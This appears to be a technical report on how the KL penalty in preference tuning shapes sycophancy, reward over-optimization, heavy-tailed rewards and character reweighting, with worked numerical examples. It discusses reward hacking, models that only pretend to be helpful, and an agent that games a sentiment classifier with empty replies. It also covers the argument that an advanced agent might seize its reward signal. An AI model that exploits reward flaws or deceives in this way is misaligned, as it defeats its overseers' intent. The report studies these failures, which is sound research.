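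In the poem example, the direction of change reverses as regularization weakens. Flattery earns a reward of 0.8, while the other answers, two thirds of them candid and one third hostile, average 0.67. Strong regularization therefore makes flattery slightly more common, even though labelers like candor best. As β falls, flattery peaks at 70.9% near β = 1.4, returns to its original 70% at about β = 0.67, and then keeps declining. An engineer who tried only values of 1 and above would conclude that preference tuning increases flattery. Sycophancy can also fall first and then rise if a few sycophantic responses earn extremely high rewards.

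### Why confident models shift less

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when a behavior has a 50% share and about 0.01 when its share is 1%. A reference model that almost always corrects a false belief, whatever the user thinks, therefore has little sycophancy for tuning to amplify. Shapira and colleagues write that such confidence "effectively eliminates the amplification effect".

A base model's confidence seems to protect its behaviour less when β is small. Suppose that flattery earns a reward 1 higher than every alternative. At β = 1, tuning raises flattery's share of responses from 1% to 2.7%, or from 50% to 73%. At β = 0.1, it ends above 99% from either starting share. For a given β, the ratio rule adds the same amount to the log odds of flattery whatever the starting share, so a model that rarely flatters is protected only while that amount is small compared with its initial log odds against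 flattery.

### Where a reward for agreement comes from

If the Bradley-Terry model fits labelers' choices between agreeing and correcting responses, the average reward gap between the two equals the average log odds of choosing the agreeing response. This average can be negative even if labelers choose agreement more often than correction. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log odds are about −0.09, so tuning with a large β makes agreement less frequent.

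To measure how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward on a similar share of prompts, roughly 30% to 40%. The instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of agreement on reward from the effect of an encouraging style.

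The team then tested whether this gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the rest. A model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it came from. These results support the predicted direction of change but don't test how the change depends on β, because the team varied N and compared only one PPO model with its starting point.

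The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief in the prompt. In this report's convention, the penalty is β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if tuning would not have amplified agreement. The resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference model does. Applying the correction to flattery in the poem example gives a penalty of 0.037 at β = 1, which brings flattery back from 70.8% to exactly 70%. At β = 0.1 there is no penalty, because tuning already reduces flattery.

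So the correction prevents tuning from making sycophancy worse, but does not reduce the sycophancy that was already there. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when users only imply their beliefs, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Computing a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. They did not train a model with either version, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

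### The reference model as a mixture of characters

A more speculative use of the ratio rule concerns the kinds of writer that a language model can imitate. Suppose that the reference model is a mixture, so that it in effect draws a character c with some prior probability and then responds as that character would:

reference(y) = Σ prior(c) × P(y given c)

Tilting the responses also reweights the characters. Each character's new weight is proportional to prior(c) × M(c), where M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over that character's responses. Two characters that respond alike on the training prompts have the same M at every β, so they keep their prior odds.

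Suppose the candid answers in the poem example come from two characters. One, with a prior of 18%, is candid about everything. The other, with a prior of 2%, is candid about poems but flatters users about their business plans. Labelers never judged answers about business plans. At β = 0.1, the first character's share rises to 61% and the second's to 6.8%. The odds between them are still 9 to 1, but the second character's share has more than tripled.

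*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) raises this problem for helpfulness training, where "an AI pretending to be helpful" can score as well as a very helpful one. If the two behave alike wherever the reward applies, changing β cannot separate them, but changing the training prompts can. If labelers also judged comments on business plans, and flattery earned 0.2 less reward than candor, the odds of candor over flattery on those prompts would rise from 9 to 1 to about 67 to 1 at β = 0.1.

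The objective doesn't fix the odds between two characters that respond identically to every training prompt, either. Shifting weight from one to the other changes neither the average reward nor the penalty, because the penalty compares only responses to those prompts. Under Bayes' rule the odds stay the same, since training provides no evidence to distinguish the characters, but a real network could drift either way. The safer conclusion is that nothing in the objective favors the sincere character.

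### How far the mixture argument holds

The argument depends on characters being coherent enough that behavior on one kind of prompt correlates with behavior on another. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) collect evidence for something close to this in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. For instance, researchers have found a direction in chatbots' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is, and the same direction already exists in the corresponding base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model.

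Neither finding shows that each character is a single unit. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. Candor about poems and candor about business plans could then come from different fragments, and there would be no single prior for "the sincere character". Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that a capable model simulates only one author at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, so they suggest that the model predicts a whole world containing the author. If so, even more hypotheses could fit the same rewards.

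Another premise is that tuning only reweights characters that are already present. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* concludes that pretraining sets a trait and post-training "only tunes its volume", meaning its strength. This adjustment is not uniform, however. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how strongly assigned personas affect a model's answers. In the OLMo-3 model, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of persona attribute and task, but it weakened contrasts between genders in all three tasks. Reweighting could produce this mixed pattern because it can favor some characters over others.

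A harder objection is that training can build something new. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that tuned models are conditioned models, and they see two ways this hypothesis could fail. Training might keep the goal-seeking machinery that the model uses to predict a helpful agent and discard the rest of the predictor. Or a simple agent that works out what earns reward might be easier for a network to encode than a full description of the right helpful character. They expect a KL penalty to help against the first failure, because the model would still have to be able to predict text in general.

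Marks and colleagues think the claim that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning is "somewhat too strong". They cite small models that seem to have learned chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, and they expect much larger amounts of post-training to make goals that belong to no character more likely. For example, a model might develop a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep a user engaged, even though none of the characters has that aim.

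The argument also assumes that each character keeps the same weight from one prompt to the next. The optimum doesn't imply this, because it is defined separately for each prompt. Support for the assumption comes from experiments on generalization. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, but not when the training prompts had explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results as inferences about what sort of character would write such code. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a transfer that is harder to explain this way. Fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters gave the assistant some of their traits, although the stories contain no direct evidence about the assistant. So traits spread between contexts, but partly through resemblance, which a Bayesian update on evidence does not explain.

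Exact ties in reward are probably rare. A reward gap of 0.01 between two characters changes their relative odds by only 11% at β = 0.1, but by a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.001. Weak regularization might therefore separate a helpful character from one that only appears helpful, but it could favour the wrong one, since a character that tailors its answers to the rater could earn slightly more. A reader commenting on *Interactions with other approaches*, the online version of one chapter by Hubinger and colleagues, suggested that penalties in practice are far weaker than Bayesian updating requires, as if the model had seen each example 50 times, which would greatly magnify a small gap but leave an exact tie unchanged.

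### Predictions for strong and weak regularization

The ratio rule also applies to rare behaviors, but their share changes much more abruptly with β. The poem example could include a reply that the reference model gives once in a million times and that receives a reward of 1.5, perhaps because it exploits a flaw in the reward model. Its optimal share would be about two in a million at β = 1, 0.05% at β = 0.1, 9% at β = 0.05 and 99% at β = 0.03. At β = 0.1, a check of 1,000 samples would more likely than not miss it. A response with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero for any positive β.

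*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on image generators, describes the same trade-off between reward and variety when those models are preference-tuned. This describes the distribution as a whole fairly well, but individual habits can depart from it. The table gives each behavior's optimal share in the poem example, with its share in the reference model in parentheses.

| Behavior | Strong regularization (β = 1) | Weak regularization (β = 0.1) |
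|---|---|---|
| Rewarded and fairly common: candor (20%) | Rises slightly, to 25% | Becomes the most common kind, at 68% |
| Rewarded slightly less but very common: flattery (70%) | Hardly changes, at 71% | Falls to 32% |
| Neutral: British spelling among candid answers (60%) | Stays at 60% | Stays at 60% |
| Neutral but more common in candid answers: British spelling overall (38%) | Stays at 38% | Rises to 50% |
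| Penalized: hostility (10%) | Falls to 5% | Almost disappears, at 0.002% |
| Rare and tied with candor: the selectively candid character (2%) | Rises to 2.5% | Rises to 6.8% |
| Very rare but rewarded most: the exploiting reply (one in a million) | Stays very rare, at two in a million | Reaches 0.05%, then 99% at β = 0.03 |

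## How much divergence a learned reward can support

The exploiting reply in the poem example shows why β can be too small. Suppose this reply is really as bad as a hostile remark, so its gold reward is 0 although its proxy reward is 1.5, and the proxy is right about everything else. The reference model's responses then have an average gold reward of 0.76. Tuning raises this average to 0.81 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 0.1. The average peaks at about 0.96 near β = 0.065, then falls to 0.90 at β = 0.05 and 0.01 at β = 0.03, where the exploiting reply makes up 99% of responses. The average proxy reward keeps rising as β decreases.

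At the best β, the divergence from the reference model is about 1.1 nats, which is the most this proxy can support. Any further divergence is over-optimization. A proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error, so the factor exp(proxy/β) in the tilted distribution equals exp(gold/β) × exp(error/β). Training therefore selects for favorable errors just as strongly as for quality.

### Normally distributed errors

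Selecting for errors doesn't have to make the model worse. Suppose that, among the reference model's responses, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and that the proxy adds an independent normal error with variance τ². Tilting then raises the average gold reward by σ²/β and the average error by τ²/β, at a divergence of (σ² + τ²)/(2β²). Solving the last expression for β and substituting gives

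gold gain = σ² × √(2 × KL / (σ² + τ²))

If both variances are 1, the gold gain is √KL. The gold gain is therefore 1 at one nat of divergence, 2 at four nats and 10 at a hundred nats, and the proxy gain is always twice as large. Gold reward rises more slowly as divergence grows but never falls, so someone who cared only about gold reward would want β as small as possible.

Noise still calls for a larger β if divergence has drawbacks of its own, such as lost variety. A response whose proxy reward is one unit above average has an expected gold reward only σ²/(σ² + τ²) units above average. If β₀ is the right coefficient for the gold reward, the right one for the proxy is β₀ × (1 + τ²/σ²), which is twice β₀ when the errors are as large as the signal (τ² = σ²).

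*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that this shrinkage holds exactly for normal errors and approximately for small bounded ones. A decline in gold reward therefore requires a different kind of error. One candidate is overestimation that grows as the model moves away from the responses on which the proxy was trained. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that such overestimation subtracts a growing term from the square-root ceiling on the gold gain, which can produce a rise followed by a dip. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty may fail to protect the gold reward at all when errors are heavy-tailed.

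### Measuring the decline

The first evidence came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which researchers trained summarizers with PPO at a range of β values and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. As β fell, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with their preferences. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported a similar optimum, with human ratings best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

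Human labels are too expensive for mapping such a curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and a tenth of the pairs were held back for validation. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized language models against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They optimized using PPO without a KL penalty and using best-of-n sampling, whose divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n.

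One example from Gao and colleagues uses a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, the 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages. Still, the pothole's score is a reminder that the gold reward is itself a model's estimate of what people prefer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture the gap between labels and what people want.

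### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold gain as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With a and b as the fitted coefficients, which differ between the two methods, the curves are

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
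|---|---|---|
| Slope | a − 2bd | a − b − b ln d |
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Divergence at the peak | a²/(4b²) | exp(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite, but it extrapolated better than the alternatives the team tried.

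In reinforcement learning, the position of the peak is very sensitive to b. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and lowering b to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats. In the experiments, a barely changed with the size of the proxy while b fell smoothly, so larger reward models supported much more divergence. The size of the language model had little effect on the peak's position. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, though the larger one improved less.

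Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, and so most of b, to responses that drift outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should therefore delay the decline. If k rounds of data collection each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same from round to round, the fitted curve implies an extra gain of b × d × ln k. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

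A divergence budget measured for one optimization method doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to degrade it. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of divergence.

### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several values of β, using a language model and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Larger penalties made the divergence level off sooner, but at any given divergence, penalized and unpenalized runs had about the same gold reward. In this experiment, the penalty acted like early stopping because it only changed how far a run diverged.

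Penalized runs did have a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Theory predicts this, since the tilted distribution has the highest average proxy reward of any model at its divergence, and a run that converges under a penalty should come closer to it than a run that is only passing through that divergence. The lack of any measurable increase in gold reward is more surprising, because if errors were normal and independent, and training selected responses only by their proxy scores, a fixed share of any proxy gain would also be a gain in gold reward.

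The team therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments. They don't know why PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

They also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). According to replies to readers under leogao's forum post announcing the work, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, some other settings had not produced this behavior, although it had recurred in other environments.

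Readers of the post asked whether a penalized model and an early-stopped one are the same model. One pointed out that their different proxy scores imply different policies, which the gold model happens to rate equally. Hubinger and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The reader added that the equivalence should no longer hold for a large proxy trained on plenty of data, because such a proxy would nearly match the gold model, so a policy that scored higher on the proxy would also score higher on the gold model. leogao guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given divergence and that the extra steps "do something weird". Another reader asked for the KL divergence between the two kinds of model, which would have helped considerably to settle the question, but the team didn't have that number available.

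In later experiments with similar setups, the penalty plays a larger role. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports PPO runs against 44-million-parameter proxies trained on data with a quarter of the labels flipped. With a single proxy, only a β of 0.2 stopped the decline in gold reward, and it considerably reduced final performance. With five proxies combined conservatively, for example by taking the lowest of their scores, a β of 0.01 was enough, so better reward estimates allowed a penalty 20 times smaller. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that training under a tighter limit on divergence still maximizes the same faulty reward, so correcting the reward is the more direct remedy.

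Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide the strongest evidence that the curve itself can move. They trained a 1-billion-parameter summarizer against a learned proxy, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, and periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. These resets should have the same optimum as a single run with a smaller β, but no fixed β matched their gold scores. The resulting model won 78% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 62% for a model trained with a fixed reference. The team argues that long training between resets settles the model in regions where small changes to it barely affect the reward, and that the proxy is more accurate there.

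In another of their experiments, every run used early stopping based on the win rate during training. Adding a penalty, with the best β for each model size, still raised win rates from 13% to 17% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 22% to 28% at 1.5 billion and from 44% to 53% at 3 billion. A penalty that only had the same effect as early stopping should have made little difference. Only the 1.5-billion comparison covers more than one repetition of the pipeline, and the runs were not matched for divergence, so the result doesn't directly refute Gao and colleagues.

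The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes further, stating that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues saw. Neither claim seems safe as a general rule. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) suggests one reason. A limit on distance from the reference model excludes some responses that the reward model scores accurately and admits others that it scores inaccurately, because the region where it is accurate isn't a ball around the reference model. In an experiment with several penalty weights, the penalized models over-optimized at smaller divergences than a method designed to model the accurate region directly.

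### How the budget grows with data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but found no clean law for how much. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that with M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

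Their theory treats tuning as a selection problem. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and for each prompt, a random fraction p of all responses is suitable. The reference model selects among suitable responses independently of their rewards, so its average gain is zero. The tuned model's selection depends on the comparisons, and two separate limits apply to its gain.

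The first comes from the divergence. A standard inequality relating averages under two distributions to the KL divergence between them gives, for any positive t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the same square-root law as in the normal case above, with perfect knowledge of the gold reward.

The data set a second limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a given prompt. Choosing one of the others gains nothing on average, because the data contain no information about them. At best, a model picks the best of the responses it has information about, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

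Aouad and colleagues show that these limits are nearly attainable by comparing every pair in a group of about √(2M) responses, which ranks the whole group. Choosing the best suitable response gives a gain of the same form, with p√(2M) in place of 2pM inside the logarithm. Taking a square root halves a logarithm, so for large budgets the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels lower the guaranteed gain by a constant factor but don't change the upper bound.

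In practice, K should grow in proportion to ln(pM), so each doubling of the data supports only about 0.35 to 0.7 extra nats, depending on the bound. β changes even less. If proxy rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, a budget of K corresponds to β = 1/√(2K), so setting K = ln(pM) gives β = 0.27 when pM is a thousand and 0.19 when it is a million. Nobody knows p for real data, so this rule describes how K should grow but can't set the budget for a particular dataset.

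Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold scores. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt. They optimized by best-of-N sampling and by reweighting the sampled responses with the tilted-distribution formula. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold gain at any strength of optimization.

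With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. Lines in √M and M did much worse, explaining 80% and 57% for the smallest proxy with best-of-N. When the team drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which flipped about a third of them, the √(ln M) line still explained about 95% to 96%. The evidence for the square root is weaker than for the logarithm, because for the smallest proxy a line in ln M fitted almost as well with noiseless labels and slightly better with noisy ones.

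These fits describe the highest gold reward reached, but the advice concerns the divergence at which it occurs, and the team did not fit that against ln M. The team also added data only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the benefit of more data may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

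The theory explains diminishing returns better than it explains decline. The proxy in its proof is the expected gold reward given the data, which doesn't systematically overestimate any response, so allowing divergence beyond the limit is useless but harmless. A trained reward network may systematically overestimate some responses. The experiment also involved no policy training, and best-of-N with 8,192 samples reaches only about 8 nats, while PPO runs in the ensemble experiments often went much further, up to about 150 nats. The logarithmic growth may well carry over to reinforcement learning, but the specific number of nats almost certainly doesn't.

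### Different dispositions behind the same score

Both studies summarize a model's behavior as one average score, but models with very different dispositions can have the same score at about the same divergence. In the poem example without the exploiting reply, a model that always flatters has an average gold reward of 0.80 and a divergence of roughly 0.35 nats. A model that gives candid criticism 55% of the time, flattery 31% and hostile remarks 14% has about the same reward and divergence.

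β may therefore have affected dispositions even though the curves in the penalty sweep overlap. The penalized and early-stopped models differed in something that the proxy rewards and the gold model doesn't, which could be length, flattery or a turn of phrase. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models give very long answers where people would prefer short ones, but Gao told a reader that they had done little qualitative analysis of the responses.

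Aouad and colleagues likewise report only rewards, but their method could also measure dispositions without training another model. They already have thousands of responses per prompt and the weight that the tilted distribution gives each one at any β. Classifying those responses as candid, flattering or hostile and adding up the weights in each class would estimate each disposition's frequency at every β, alongside the gold reward.

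## Large changes in behaviour at a small divergence

A small divergence from the reference model keeps a tuned model's common behaviors close to the reference, but a rare behavior can still become many times more common. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that at a divergence of K nats, the probability of any kind of response can change by at most √(K/2), which is ten percentage points at 0.02 nats. But a behavior that starts at one in a million gains only about one percentage point when it becomes 10,000 times as common. If the behavior is harmful enough, that increase may matter more than anything else the tuning changed.

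### The cost of a rare behavior

Suppose that some kind of response has probability p under the reference model and q under the tuned model. The divergence must then be at least

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

A model reaches this minimum by multiplying the probability of every response of that kind by q/p and rescaling all the others equally. Any other way of moving from p to q gives a larger divergence.

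By this formula, raising a one-in-a-million behavior to 1% of responses requires a divergence of 0.082 nats. Raising flattery from 20% to 50% in the poem example requires nearly three times as much, 0.223 nats. Making the rare behavior certain requires ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A budget of 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues chose for their fiction experiment, would allow the rare behavior to rise to about 76% of responses.

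The divergence at 1% is small because it is an average over the tuned model's responses. The rare response is 10,000 times as likely as before, so its log ratio is 9.2, but only one response in a hundred contributes that amount. The divergence therefore grows roughly in proportion to how often the tuned model shows the behaviour, but only with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour used to be. If the reference model had shown it once in a billion responses, the divergence at 1% would still be only 0.15 nats.

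Engineers could easily miss such a change in the measured divergence. A batch of 64 responses is slightly more likely than not to contain no example of a behavior that occurs in 1% of responses, and the estimated divergence is then just below zero. Averaging over prompts hides even larger changes. A model that always showed the one-in-a-million behavior on 1% of prompts, and matched the reference model on the rest, would have an average divergence of 0.14 nats.

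None of this makes the change likely, because the behavior must also be rewarded and training must sample it. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution raises a one-in-a-million response to 1% only if its reward is about 0.92 higher than that of the alternatives. A run that samples a million responses from the reference model has a 37% chance of never producing that response.

### Rewards with heavy tails

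A reward advantage of 0.92 is ordinary, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) studies rewards that are occasionally enormous. Let T(x) be the probability that a response from the reference model earns a reward above x. The reward is heavy-tailed, as in a power law, if T(x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(tx) × T(x) grows without limit for every positive t. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as in a normal or exponential distribution.

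The team proves that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward, however high, with any positive divergence, however small. When the reward is light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

The proof uses a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t from T(t) to c/t, where c is the desired gain. The average reward then rises by about c or more, and the divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln[1/T(t)]. Whether the divergence shrinks as t rises depends on how fast the logarithm grows. With c = 10 and a power-law tail, T(t) = 1/t³, a threshold of 1,000 means raising a one-in-a-billion event to 1%, which gives a divergence of 0.15 nats. A threshold of 1,000,000 means raising a far rarer event to one in 100,000, which gives only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, T(t)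 = exp(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats at both thresholds, because the logarithm equals t and cancels the t in c/t.

With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing sum Z is infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist and the usual predictions fail. If the gold reward is light-tailed and only the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a model can have a huge proxy reward at almost no divergence, yet a gold reward no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

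The theorem establishes only that such models exist, and other models with equally high scores may be much better. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With a fixed β, they think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. When the divergence is fixed, a model can make its exploits more extreme by exploiting less often or by letting the quality of its other responses fall. Once exploits supply most of the reward, that drop in quality lowers the total reward less.

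A model with a length limit has only finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The team accepts this and counts a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. Engineers can also impose a lower maximum by clipping rewards, but this can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

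### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with light tails.

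Samples of this size are too small to capture one-in-a-million responses, so the team also searched directly for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model, so using it for 1% of responses would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats. Its reward was only about two units above average. This is far from the enormous gains at a small divergence that the theorem describes, although a stronger search might find something worse.

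So current evidence gives little reason to blame heavy tails for over-optimization, but a KL penalty may still not make these rewards safe. The team's guarantee for light tails, that gold reward keeps growing as β shrinks, also requires the error to be independent of the gold reward and the gold reward to have no upper limit. They expect independence to fail in practice. For example, the proxy might make large errors on responses of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. Even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, strong optimization would then select middling responses that the proxy overrates.

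More recent work has mostly had to create heavy tails to study them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model after raising its proxy scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the signs. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes the extremes far larger. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the divergence grew. It rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties, which give more weight to large probability ratios.

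The experiment shows that the failure can happen in a trained language model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tail's shape. Raising a score of 3 to the eighth power gives 6,561, and the team kept β at 1, so the KL penalty was also much weaker relative to the largest rewards. A Rényi penalty of order above one is never smaller than the KL penalty at the same β, so it regularizes more strongly as well as differently.

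In another of their experiments, the policy learned to exploit weaknesses in an unmodified reward model, and the rewards developed a heavy upper tail. The pattern under the two kinds of penalty was the same. This is more worrying than the artificial case, because a reward model's scores can look light-tailed on the reference model's responses but have heavier tails on the responses that optimization finds. Theoretical guarantees are still limited. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with an imperfect reward, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails for future work.

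### When the reference model is itself an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reference model is often only a prediction of what trusted people would do. Suppose these people would never take a certain harmful action, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in a million. The people's divergence from the predictor is then a millionth of a nat, so training the predictor on their behavior barely corrects the mistake. A tuned model can raise the action's probability to 1% at a divergence of 0.08 nats from the predictor, even though its divergence from the people is then infinite.

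This mistake is reasonable for a careful predictor. Cohen and colleagues model such a predictor as a Bayesian mixture of all computable predictors, in which shorter programs get more prior weight (Solomonoff induction). For each program in the mixture, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event occurs and then pursues reward. If describing the event and the pursuit of reward takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Until the event occurs, both programs make the same predictions, so data cannot change their relative weight. The selectively candid character in the poem example kept its prior odds for the same reason.

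When the event occurs, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the mixture predicts reward-seeking, so a tuned model can switch to it while adding at most Δ bits of divergence, or 0.69 × Δ nats. The theorem shows that after any event that has never happened before, some policy earns almost the maximum reward from then on. Its total divergence from the predictor is at most the combined length of the shortest programs for the reward function, the event and one number used in the calculation, plus a constant. This bound doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how harmless the training data was.

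More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. This progress is extremely slow, because the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The conclusion also requires that the optimizer be capable enough to find the high-reward policy and that this policy be bad. Cohen and colleagues defend the second premise for advanced agents in the real world, where taking control of the reward signal might be the surest way to get near-maximal reward. Neither premise obviously holds for a chatbot that writes one answer at a time.

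With Δ = 20 bits, the bound on the divergence for the switch is 13.9 nats, about what it takes to make a one-in-a-million behavior certain. But Δ includes code for a planner, so 1,000 bits might be more realistic. The bound would then be 693 nats, which is far above the divergence usually allowed for a single response but less than 0.001 nats per action for an agent that takes a million actions.

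### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. A classifier rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent's network limited the agent's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats in each 256-token conversation.

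With 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the 20-nat agent to untuned Mixtral in 11% of pairs and the 10-nat agent in 15%.

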